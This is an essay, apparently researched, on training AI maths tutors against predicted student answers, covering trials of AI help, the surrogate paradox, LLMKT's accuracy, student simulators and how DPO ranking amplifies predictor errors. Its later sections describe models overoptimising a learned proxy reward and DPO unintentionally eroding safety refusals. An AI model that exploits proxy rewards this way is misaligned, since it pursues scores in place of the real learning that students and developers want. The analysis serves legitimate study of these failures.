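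The timing of practice is a bigger worry. Practising the same thing over and over usually improves performance in the session, but spreading the practice out usually leads to better learning. Baddeley and Longman found that British postal workers learning to type postcodes learned the keystrokes more effectively when their practice was more spread out. Training a tutor on next answers instead favours asking another question just like the one the student has answered. Soderstrom and Bjork go further and say that the conditions that produce the most errors in practice often produce the most learning. However, a question can also be so hard that the student learns nothing from it.

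The Tennessee trial includes a large recent example, separate from its test of AI help. Oreopoulos and colleagues also randomised whether students had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. Among students without AI help, this rule raised the share who managed three in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but a week later it had made no detectable difference to their test results. The students under the rule completed 4.6 more questions on average but got only 1.2 more right, about a quarter of the extra ones. They could have been guessing until they had a run of luck, or trying but struggling, and the researchers couldn't tell which. They could say that pushing more students over the platform's threshold for mastery hadn't, by itself, produced more lasting learning.

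### Taking the AI away

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, describe a trial with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and they then sat a closed-book exam without AI. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem. The practice and exam scores both counted towards the students' grades.

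The researchers randomised whole classes to one of three kinds of help during practice. Some had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, with instructions to help with the problem. The rest had GPT Tutor, a guarded version of the same chat window. Its prompt contained the correct solution and the mistakes that teachers expected, and told the model to give hints without ever giving the full solution. Scores run from 0 to 1:

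| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base (unguarded) | 0.137 higher (+48%) | 0.054 lower (−17%) |
| GPT Tutor (guarded) | 0.361 higher (+127%) | 0.004 lower (no detectable difference) |

Students most often asked GPT Base for the answer, and GPT-4, the model behind it, was right only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues found no evidence that students scored lower in the exam because it had taught them wrong methods. Students did worse in practice on the problems where the model tended to reason wrongly, but they had no detectable extra loss on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students were mostly copying. If so, today's far more accurate models would raise the practice scores of students who copy without obviously helping them in the exam.

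GPT Tutor is a closer match for the tutor that Scarlatos and colleagues trained, because both give hints without giving the answer. Its students scored more than twice as high in practice but showed no measurable gain in the exam. The standard error on the exam difference is 0.013, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.03 lower to 0.02 higher. This leaves room for a small benefit, but one far smaller than the practice gain. One likely reason for the gap is that GPT Tutor told students whether their answers were right, so they could keep correcting their work until it was right.

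It isn't clear why so much guided practice didn't help more. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that students may have lost interest once they realised that GPT Tutor wouldn't give them answers. The chat records don't fit this very well, because students using GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem than those using GPT Base, and the number grew over the four sessions. Students also misjudged the tools' effects. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it.

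The exam came straight after practice, so this trial measured the third outcome on the ladder, solving a new problem alone, but not how much students retained in the following weeks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several such experiments, including one by Barcaui that tested people without warning 45 days later. Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. The study had only 120 participants.

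Help with homework can also fail to improve exam results. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proof in which 75 randomly chosen students got AI support earlier than the other 78. While only the early group had it, they scored higher on homework, averaging 100.5 against 95.9 on one assignment (bonus questions allowed scores above 100). On the next midterm, which everyone took without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

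Other results are better for AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with AI access gained about a quarter more from a single learning session than students without it, and they were still ahead a week later, though by less. Some of the immediate difference may come from cheating, since the students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* reports that students who learned with LearnLM, a Google model supervised by a human tutor, had a success rate of 66% on later and harder topics, compared with 61% for students with human tutors alone and 56% for those who got fixed hints.

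What students ask for may explain some of this disagreement. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant for part of the set and could get a solution by typing "answer?". Once the assistant was removed, they did worse than the others on identical problems and were less persistent. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* notes that in trials of this kind the harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In another experiment it reviews, the gains were mainly among people who had asked the AI to explain concepts. But the participants chose what to ask, and the more motivated ones may have preferred explanations.

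### The surrogate paradox

Medical statisticians have studied the general form of this problem. They call a proxy a "surrogate" when a trial measures it because the real outcome would take too long or cost too much to measure. For example, heart attack survivors with many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors commonly prescribed drugs that suppress such beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, on patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

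This is the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, people with a better surrogate tend to have better outcomes, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. It sounds contradictory, but some invented figures show how it could happen with two tutors and 100 students each:

| | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who answer correctly in the dialogue | 40 | 80 |
| Of these, number who pass a later test | 32 (80%) | 40 (50%) |
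| Students who answer incorrectly | 60 | 20 |
| Of these, number who pass a later test | 18 (30%) | 2 (10%) |
| Total who pass | 50 | 42 |

With either tutor, a student who answers correctly is much more likely to pass later. Yet Tutor B's students give twice as many correct answers as the other tutor's students, and fewer of Tutor B's students pass.

The results for GPT Base follow the same pattern. GPT Base raised practice scores but lowered exam scores, even though the two scores were very probably correlated across students, since those with better grades the year before did better on both.

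In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed that the paradox requires at least one of three conditions, each of which could plausibly arise in tutoring. First, the treatment may do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate. A tutor that supplies the method gets a correct answer but takes away the student's chance to work the method out. Second, the surrogate and the outcome may share a common cause. Able students answer correctly now and remember more later, which makes correct answers look more useful than they are. Third, the treatment may improve the surrogate for one group, while a better surrogate helps only another group. An easier question might change the answers only of students who were guessing, when only students who had nearly understood would benefit from answering correctly.

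A tutor's developers therefore can't justify training on next answers just by showing that students who answer correctly in dialogues later do better in tests, because that would be true of both tutors in the table. They would have to compare tutors, or versions of one tutor, and find out whether those that get more correct answers from students also leave them able to do more alone.

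## What predictors of student answers get wrong

A tutor trained with a perfect predictor could still learn to ask easy questions, and existing predictors are far from perfect. Given one correct and one incorrect reply from simulated students, LLMKT, the predictor behind the strawberry figures, gives the correct one the higher predicted chance of being right about three times in four, and it does so less often for real students. Even a high score on this test would be weak evidence that a predictor can choose between two tutor messages for the same student, which is what training a tutor requires.

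### From "True" and "False" to a probability

Scarlatos and colleagues made LLMKT by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, the same small model that they later trained as a tutor. The prompt contains the dialogue up to the tutor's latest message and a knowledge component that the message involves, and asks whether the student has mastered that component. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and LLMKT uses the scores for just two words, "True" and "False". If these are $v_T$ and $v_F$, the estimated mastery of component $k$ is

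$$z_k = \frac{e^{v_T}}{e^{v_T}+e^{v_F}}.$$

Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 1 for "True" gives 0.73. The predicted chance of a correct reply is the average over all $K$ components:

$$y = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k.$$

Fine-tuning pushes this average towards 1 where the student's reply was correct and towards 0 where it was wrong.

Averaging the estimates for each skill lets a strong skill make up for a missing one. Suppose the estimates are 0.95 for halving a number and 0.20 for knowing that profit excludes costs. The average is about 0.58, although a student who lacks the second skill will probably get the profit wrong. Multiplying the estimates would give 0.19. Scarlatos and colleagues found that averaging gave better predictions of students' replies than multiplying, which suggests that the estimates aren't literally probabilities of mastery. Training doesn't require them to be,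 because each label covers a whole reply. In MathDial, 83% of the labelled turns involve more than one skill, so the estimates for single skills can be well off as long as their average fits the label.

### How good the predictions are

Researchers usually score such predictors by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. For example, if answers with predicted chances of 0.8 and 0.4 are correct and one with 0.6 is wrong, the predictor has ordered one of the two correct-incorrect pairs properly, so its AUC is 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every predicted chance doesn't change it.

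Scarlatos and colleagues tested LLMKT on MathDial and on CoMTA, a small set of conversations between real students and Khanmigo. In *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) later trained and tested LLMKT on a larger set of chats between real students and human tutors on the maths platform Eedi.

| Dialogues | Students | AUC | Accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner outcome |
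|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | Simulated by GPT-3.5 | 0.767 | 68.4% | 52.6% |
| CoMTA | Real | 0.658 | 58.0% | 57.8% |
| Eedi | Real | 0.649 | 64.2% | Not reported |

On CoMTA, LLMKT was hardly more accurate than always predicting "correct". A shortage of training data could explain that, since CoMTA has only 623 labelled replies. It is less likely to explain the Eedi result, because Eedi's 1,573 training dialogues aren't many fewer than MathDial's 2,235. Real students may be harder to predict than GPT-3.5, though Eedi and MathDial also differ in their tutors and problems.

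When Scarlatos and colleagues introduced LLMKT, they described its AUC of around 0.76 as "relatively low", since the best predictors for ordinary sequences of test questions can exceed 0.80. They pointed out that dialogues are short and that students in them do unpredictable things, such as asking a question back or skipping to the final answer. In the tutor paper, they cited the same 0.76 and called LLMKT "highly accurate". It clearly beat every other method they had tried on MathDial, the best of which reached 0.66, but AUC can't show whether it is accurate enough to train a tutor.

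### Errors in the labels

GPT-4o labelled the student replies "correct" or "incorrect" with access to the whole dialogue. Three former maths teachers checked its labels for 30 of the CoMTA dialogues and accepted 93% of them. Nobody checked the MathDial labels this way. GPT-4o did worse on the last reply of a dialogue, matching CoMTA's own answer key only 76% of the time. Scarlatos and colleagues explain that earlier replies are easier to mark because the tutor's next message often reveals whether the student was right. The teachers also found last replies hard to mark, and did only slightly better than GPT-4o on their 30 dialogues.

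Random mistakes in the labels make a predictor look worse than it is. If 7% of the MathDial labels were wrong at random, a predictor with a true AUC of 0.81 would score about 0.77. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because the predictor learns them, and its predictions then match test labels that contain the same mistakes. For example, GPT-4o sometimes marked a reply as correct when a student said no after the tutor asked whether they knew a concept. With enough such labels, a predictor would learn to predict correct answers to questions like "Do you know what profit means?", and training on its predictions would favour tutors that ask them.

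The simulated students in MathDial are another source of error. Scarlatos and colleagues left MathDial out of their analysis of how mastery changes during a dialogue because a preliminary look suggested that these students didn't behave like real ones.

### Telling students apart and telling messages apart

AUC measures how well a predictor ranks replies from different students at different points in different dialogues. Training a tutor instead requires the predictor to compare candidate messages for one student at one moment. A predictor can have a high AUC and still rank those messages no better than chance.

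Suppose half the students in a set of dialogues are strong and half are weak. Tutors send each group equal numbers of a better and a worse message, and the students reply as follows (invented figures):

| | Correct replies | Wrong replies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong student, better message | 45 | 5 |
| Strong student, worse message | 35 | 15 |
| Weak student, better message | 20 | 30 |
| Weak student, worse message | 10 | 40 |

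A predictor that only distinguishes strong students from weak ones would give every strong student a 0.8 chance of answering correctly and every weak one 0.3. Its AUC is 0.75, close to LLMKT's on MathDial, but it would be useless for training a tutor because it gives both messages the same chance for any given student. A predictor that only distinguishes better messages from worse ones would always rank the better message higher, yet its AUC is 0.60. One that does both perfectly has an AUC of 0.80. In this example, a predictor that can already tell students apart therefore gains only 0.05 in AUC from also telling better messages from worse ones, which is the skill a tutor's training needs.

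LLMKT responds to what the tutor writes. In one CoMTA dialogue, the tutor asks a student what is important in a geometry problem and gets a correct answer, then asks how to use it to find a point on a line. LLMKT's estimate for the skill of dividing a line in a given ratio falls from 0.62 to 0.35, and the student gets this harder question wrong. Predictors that use only past results and knowledge components reach an AUC of at most 0.64 on MathDial, so LLMKT gains a good deal from the text. But the text includes the student's own words as well as the tutor's latest message. Scarlatos and colleagues report no test of LLMKT with that message removed, which would show how much of its AUC depends on it.

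The tutor study includes one test of ranking alternative messages at the same point in a conversation. Scarlatos and colleagues compared LLMKT's predictions with the two university students' rankings of the three tutors' messages. The average Kendall's tau was 0.08. If there are no ties, this means agreeing on the order of about 54 pairs in 100, where chance would give 50. The two university students agreed with each other no better, so their rankings are a poor standard for judging LLMKT.

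LLMKT also made nearly equal predictions for many competing messages. The score threshold keeps many of these near-ties out of the training pairs, so the comparisons used to train the tutor may be more reliable than those the annotators judged. However, choosing the highest-scoring messages also tends to select those for which LLMKT's predictions are too high.

### What past dialogues can't show

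Another problem arises because tutors don't choose their messages at random. Suppose a tutor mostly says "try again" to students who are close to the answer and mostly gives hints to students who are stuck (again with invented figures):

| | Correct after "try again" | Correct after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Students close to the answer | 56 of 80 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Students who are stuck | 2 of 20 (10%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
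| All students | 58 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The hint works better for both groups, but across all students "try again" is followed by correct replies more often. A predictor will correctly favour the hint if it can infer from the dialogue which students are close to the answer. Otherwise it will favour "try again". Its predictions for new dialogues by the same tutor may still be quite accurate, but they will mislead anyone who uses them to decide what the tutor should say.

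This problem is probably milder in MathDial than it would be in a school. MathDial's tutors typed to a simulated student they had never met, so the text given to LLMKT contains much of what guided their choices. A teacher who hears a pupil hesitate, or who has taught the pupil for a year, acts on information that isn't in the transcript. Replacing simulated students with real ones would therefore remove one error but could make this one worse, unless someone also randomised the tutors' messages.

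The records also contain student replies only to the human tutors' messages. LLMKT's scores for messages by GPT-4o or a Llama model therefore rest on the assumption that students would react to them much as the training dialogues suggest, even though GPT-4o's hints are usually fuller than a human tutor's.

### Shared skill labels and shared dialogues

The way Scarlatos and colleagues scored the candidate messages may have distorted the rankings. LLMKT requires labels for the knowledge components each message involves. They used the labels already in the dataset, which GPT-4o had assigned to the human tutors' messages, and they don't describe relabelling the new candidates. This implies that LLMKT scored all the candidates at a given point in a dialogue as though they required the same skills.

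In the strawberry dialogue, the human tutor asks the student to try calculating the profit again, while the trained tutor's question is 50 divided by 2. If the label for that point was multi-step word problems, LLMKT was estimating the student's mastery of multi-step word problems in both cases, and a simple division question raised the estimate. Using the same labels prevents a candidate from scoring higher merely because it has an easier label, but a message that requires a different skill then gets an estimate for the wrong skill.

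LLMKT had also probably already trained on most of the dialogues used to train the tutor, since both sets came from MathDial's original training portion. Those dialogues include the simulated student's actual reply to the human tutor's message. If LLMKT's weights retained any trace of that reply, its prediction for the human's message would be affected more than its predictions for the other three candidates. Predicted correctness would be too high where the student had answered correctly and too low where the student hadn't. This, and not only concision, could be why human messages often beat GPT-4o's on predicted correctness.

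Nobody has measured this effect. It may be small, because LLMKT was trained for only a few passes and its developers kept the version that did best on held-out dialogues. The usual remedy is to split the dialogues into parts and score each part with a predictor trained on the others. MathDial's test dialogues don't have this problem, because neither training set included them.

### Separating the student from the question

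LLMKT's estimate of a student's mastery of a skill depends on what the tutor asks next, though mastery itself shouldn't. Huang and colleagues tried to separate the student's ability from the question's difficulty. Their model estimates ability from the problem and the dialogue so far, using the scores for "GOOD" and "BAD" in place of "True" and "False". It then estimates the difficulty of the tutor's new question from the scores for "HARD" and "EASY". The Rasch formula converts the difference between ability and difficulty into the probability of a correct reply, with one extra parameter, fitted to the data, that sets how sharply the probability changes with that difference. If this worked well, it would show when a tutor had raised its score just by asking an easier question.

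The gains so far are small, with AUC rising by 0.004 on the Eedi dialogues and by 0.006 on MathDial. Huang and colleagues also compared the predicted difficulty of each knowledge component with the error rate in real students' replies. The correlation was 0.37, so the predictions account for about 14% of the variation in error rates. Some of the mismatch is probably due to chance, because some components had few replies.

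The split between ability and difficulty is also partly arbitrary. Adding the same amount to both leaves the predicted chance of a correct answer unchanged, and both estimates depend on the dialogue so far. In one Eedi dialogue, the estimated ability rises from 0.22 to 0.63 while the student gets four out of five answers wrong. Huang and colleagues interpret this as gradual learning with the tutor's help, and it may be, but there is little sign of it in the student's answers.

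### How closely simulated students match real ones

A student simulator has a harder task than LLMKT because it has to write the reply, but researchers can then compare that reply with what the real student wrote. They have often skipped such checks. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites an earlier review that found no formal validation in almost half of the simulated-learner studies from 2010 to 2019.

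*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a "competence paradox", in which a model that can already solve a problem keeps that ability even when prompted to act as a beginner. Its mistakes tend to be slips in an expert's reasoning, whereas a real student's mistakes often come from a stable misunderstanding. A student who treats sales as profit should do so again on the next profit problem, but a model simulating that student may well answer correctly. Yuan and colleagues also distinguish simulating performance (what a student would answer now) from simulating learning (how the student changes). They think training an adaptive tutor requires simulating learning, and LLMKT simulates only performance.

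In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos and colleagues had several simulators write the next student reply in real Eedi dialogues. They measured how often the simulated and real replies were both right or both wrong, and how often the simulator made the same error when the real student was wrong.

| Simulator | Agreed on correctness | Made the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned on real replies | 55.6% | 8.2% |
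| The same, after preference training | 57.5% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on real replies | 56.7% | 6.6% |
| The same, after preference training | 57.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4.1, told to act as a student | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1, also given a personality profile | 60.4% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of how the student behaves in this dialogue | 67.6% | 18.7% |

The prompted models score higher on correctness mainly because they usually gave the right answer, and the real students were right more often than not. A more realistic simulator can score lower on this measure. If students are right 70% of the time, a simulator that is always right agrees with them 70% of the time. One that is right on a random 70% of turns agrees with them only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), even though it gives the same proportion of right answers as the students. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the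 fine-tuned models had a more realistic mix of right and wrong answers, and wrote replies closer to real students' in length and style.

The error figures are more worrying. No simulator could match every error, since the same student might make a different one on another day, and nobody knows how high a perfect simulator would score. But GPT-4.1 reproduced fewer than one in five errors even with the summary in the last row, which revealed the student's actual errors. Three people with experience of teaching or tutoring maths checked a sample by hand and also found low match rates, about 6% for the preference-trained 8B model and 24% for GPT-4.1 with the summary.

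Preference training used the average of seven measures to choose the better of two simulated replies. It improved nearly all the measures but made error matching worse. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models reproduced the student's actual mistake so rarely that there were too few good examples to learn from. This matters because a hint about the wrong mistake is little use to a student. If the simulator makes different mistakes from the real student, the tutor will be rewarded for correcting the simulator's mistakes instead of the student's.

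### A student who is too easily taught

Yang and colleagues built their simulator, StudentSim, from more detailed records of real people. They first trained a small language model on the pooled records of many students, then made a separate version for each of 60 people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths students. The fidelity score measures how well a simulator reproduces what a person did, and the responsiveness score measures how often it corrects a mistake after reading a tutor's advice.

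In chess, StudentSim predicted the player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 45% for Maia2, a model built to predict human moves, and 23% for GPT-5.4 when given a description of the player. The gap was much smaller in maths, where StudentSim picked the student's actual answer from four options 64% of the time and GPT-5.4 61%. StudentSim scored 0.91 for responsiveness in chess and 0.92 in maths, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.72 and 0.71.

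Unlike the fidelity scores, those responsiveness scores don't measure how closely a simulator matches real behaviour. The chess players' mistakes are real, but a language model wrote the advice afterwards and the players never saw it. A simulated player scores a point by switching to the chess engine's best move, so a simulator that immediately takes every piece of advice does best, even if it is far easier to teach than the person it represents. Some of the advice names the best move, so a simulated player can follow it without understanding why the move is better.

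Yang and colleagues acknowledge that how real students would react is an open question for controlled studies. They rightly argue that a simulator has to respond to advice if it is to help train a tutor, but it also has to respond differently to good and bad advice. If a simulated player finds the best move after nine messages in ten, many messages get the same reward, including some that might have confused a real player. The advice a tutor writes early in training may be worse than the advice in the test, in which case the rewards could vary more. Giving the simulator vague or misleading advice and measuring how often it still finds the best move would help show how much its responses depend on the quality of the advice.

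They also used StudentSim to train a chess tutor. The tutor wrote advice on a real player's mistake, the simulator chose a new move, and the reward depended on how much better that move was according to the chess engine Stockfish. This experiment used the pooled version of StudentSim, which represents players in general. Eight competitive chess players then rated advice from three tutors without knowing which was which:

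| Tutor | Free of misleading factual errors | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The players rated the StudentSim tutor best on all three measures. The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student was slightly less accurate than the same tutor without reinforcement learning.

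It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from having a more realistic simulated student. Unlike the GPT-5.4 reward, StudentSim's reward also included a penalty for advice that misdescribed the board and a score for following the intended teaching style. These additions closely match two of the qualities the players rated, accuracy and personalisation, where the StudentSim tutor had its largest leads. On the quality of the guidance, it was only 0.23 points ahead of the tutor trained with GPT-5.4.

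Yang and colleagues credit the simulator with the extras too, because both read its internal states, which GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. That is a practical reason to use an open simulator, but training a tutor on StudentSim's moves alone would better test whether its realism helps. The raters also judged only the written advice. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the advice improved anyone's chess, or whether it would work as well on student models that weren't used in the training.

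## How ranking and preference training turn prediction errors into tutor behaviour

LLMKT's errors reach the tutor in two steps. Ranking the candidate messages favours those that LLMKT has scored too highly, and DPO then trains the tutor model to write more messages like the top-ranked ones. Some of the errors cancel out in this process, while others grow much larger.

### The optimiser's curse

Ranking favours overrated messages, so the top-scored one does worse on average than predicted. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens whenever someone picks the option with the highest estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average). They were writing about business decisions, in which an analyst ranks investments by estimated value and the chosen one tends to be worth less than estimated.

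The disappointment grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* considers options that are all equally good, with normally distributed errors. With three options, the winner falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with thirty by about two. If the options really differ, the best one wins more often and the disappointment shrinks. In Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) to their original figures, three options whose true values are one standard deviation of the error apart give an average disappointment of 0.54 standard deviations, and the best option wins 73% of the time. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.07 and the best option wins 98% of the time.

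Candidate tutor messages are probably close together in quality, since they all reply to the same student about the same mistake. Take four candidates, with invented figures. Their real chances of getting a correct reply vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. If both are normal and independent, the predictions have a standard deviation of

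$$\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.10^2} \approx 0.112.$$

The highest of four draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks about 0.115 better than the average candidate. As with the pupil who wins the quiz partly by luck, only some of this lead is real. The real share is

$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2 + 0.10^2} = 0.2,$$

which makes the winner 0.023 better than average. The other 0.092 is error. Ranking still helps, since a perfect predictor would have gained only 0.051. But anyone who took the predictions at face value would think they had gained more than twice as much as there was to gain.

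DPO trains on pairs of messages, and the same arithmetic applies to them. If the predictions for two messages differ by 0.2, the real difference is 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.063, so there is a 26% chance that the message marked as worse is actually better.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, with a stronger pull on noisier estimates. If the predictor is equally noisy for every candidate, all the predictions shrink by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change. The ranking can change if the noise differs between candidates, which seems likely here because LLMKT was trained on student replies to human tutors and none to GPT-4o.

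Suppose a typical message has a 0.50 chance of getting a correct reply, and real chances again vary by 0.05. The predictor gives a human tutor's message 0.60, with an error spread of 0.05, and GPT-4o's message 0.65, with an error spread of 0.15. The adjustment lowers the human's score to 0.55 and GPT-4o's to 0.515, so the human's message ranks higher. Scarlatos and colleagues used the raw predictions, which would put GPT-4o's message first in this example.

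### What a score threshold removes

Scarlatos and colleagues discarded pairs with nearly equal scores to remove the noisier comparisons. The table applies such a threshold to the invented figures above.

| Smallest gap allowed between predictions | Pairs kept | Kept pairs in the wrong order | Kept pairs won by an overrated short question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 35% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 27% | 83% |
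| 0.2 | 21% | 20% | 90% |

The second and third columns assume that all errors are random. The last column adds a bias, with the predictor overrating every message that ends in a short question by 0.1. It covers pairs in which exactly one message ends that way. In this example, these messages are no better or worse than others, so they should win half the time.

Raising the threshold reduces random misorderings in the training data but strengthens the bias towards short questions. A threshold of 0.2 discards four in five pairs, and a fifth of the remaining pairs are still in the wrong order. To beat a short question by 0.2, another message must also overcome the 0.1 that the predictor wrongly adds to the short question's score. Few messages do, so the short question wins most of the pairs that pass the threshold.

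Scarlatos and colleagues' default settings require a gap of 0.2 between two messages with equal rubric grades. When the grades differ, the rubric could offset the bias only if GPT-4o marks down the messages that LLMKT overrates. GPT-4o gave full marks to the trained tutor's request to divide 50 by 2.

### From a bias to a habit

Training adjusts weights that the tutor model uses in every dialogue, so features that winning messages tend to share affect what it writes about problems it has never seen. The method depends on this generalisation, but features that win only because the predictor overrates them generalise just as well.

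Random errors matter much less, because they favour a feature in some pairs and count against it in others. Suppose that naming the student's mistake really raises the chance of a correct reply by 0.05, with the same spreads as before. A message that names the mistake will get the higher prediction only 62% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. But in 1,000 comparisons, such messages will get the higher prediction about 624 times, and chance will rarely move that total by more than 30, so the tutor model still gets a clear signal.

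The overrated short question, which has no real advantage, would win about 736 of 1,000 pairs. Collecting more pairs would make the estimates of both win rates more precise, but training would still favour the useless feature over the useful one.

A simple case shows how strong the habit can become. Let the tutor model change only how often it ends a message with a short question, and let $q$ be the share of comparisons that such messages win. If training multiplies the odds of a short question by $e^s$, the average DPO loss is

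$$-q\log\sigma(\beta s) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta s).$$

This is lowest when $\sigma(\beta s) = q$, or

$$s = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With $q = 0.736$, the logarithm is about 1.03. At $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of ending a message with a short question rise nearly eightfold, so a tutor that began by doing this in 30% of its messages would do it in 77%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the setting that Scarlatos and colleagues used, the odds rise by a factor of more than 20,000, and practically every message ends in a short question. Their training was far too short to approach this limit. Still, if a feature wins three comparisons in four, the loss keeps rewarding more of it well after it appears in three messages in four.

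Scarlatos and colleagues found that the trained tutor was more likely to ask a question, while the other tutors often told the student to do something. Questions may make it easier for students to reply correctly, or LLMKT may overestimate how much they help, and either would produce the same preference pairs.

Reliance on length is the best-documented habit of this kind. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which models trained with DPO kept writing longer answers after the answers had stopped getting better. They also measured how much of the change in an answer's likelihood during training could be explained by its length. Length explained more in smaller models and in models anchored more tightly to the reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little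 room to move away from the reference model, relies on the simplest features that separate preferred answers from rejected ones. If so, raising $\beta$ would slow a tutor's drift but might leave it more dependent on crude features. For a tutor, the crude feature might well be brevity, since the human tutors' short messages often did well with LLMKT.

If the tutor's average prediction of 0.65 is too high, the most likely reason is a consistent bias in LLMKT rather than random error. The optimiser's curse doesn't inflate the average directly, because the tutor wrote one message at each point in the test and nobody selected it for its score. Errors unrelated to anything the tutor had learned would mostly cancel out over 3,101 turns.

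### Messages that nobody scored

The DPO loss can fall even when both messages in a pair become less likely. The probability they lose goes to other messages, possibly ones that no predictor scored.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give a small example. A model can write three answers, A, B and C. One training pair prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, so the loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. The loss is just as low whether the model writes A and B half the time each or writes C almost every time, because no pair mentions C. Contradictions like this shouldn't occur at a single point in the tutoring data, where each message has one score. But random misorderings can produce something similar across dialogues, when much the same message wins at one point and loses at another.

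They also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. With DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, both sequences became less likely, and the network gave substantial probability to some sequences outside the pair.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the falling probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". They found it in language models trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell at one stage from 0.99 to 0.03. This was harmless because the gains went largely to variants such as lowercase "yes". The effect was harmful in OLMo-1B, a smaller model trained to prefer "No" to "Never", because the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

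In one study, using DPO to train a version of Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests reduced the share it refused from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model. For these pairs, lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers the probability of the preferred one. Filtering out the most similar pairs prevented the loss of refusals.

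Candidate tutor messages may often be similar in this way, because they discuss the same mistake in the same problem. The score threshold doesn't prevent this, because it requires only a difference in score, and two messages that ask for half of $50 in slightly different words can differ in score through prediction error alone. Scarlatos and colleagues report the loss on validation pairs but not how the probability of the winning messages changed. The examples they print all read like ordinary tutoring, so a change as drastic as the collapse in refusals is unlikely.

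Some fall in the probability of preferred answers may be necessary. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that quality at first improved as preferred answers became less likely, and declined only after their probability fell further. A tutor loses nothing by shifting probability from one good hint to an equally good one, but it gets worse if the probability goes to messages that share the preferred hints' surface features and lack what made them useful.

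### When the true score starts to fall

If prediction errors were purely random, more selection should always help a little, because a fixed share of every predicted gain would be real. In practice, optimising a learned proxy can reduce performance on the true goal. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the proxy score is still rising but performance on the true goal has stalled or begun to fall.

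Measuring overoptimisation with people would take a huge number of judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, used a model in their place. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defined what counted as a good answer. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with both the proxy and the gold model. The experiments date from 2022 and used GPT-3 models, but later work has largely kept the design.

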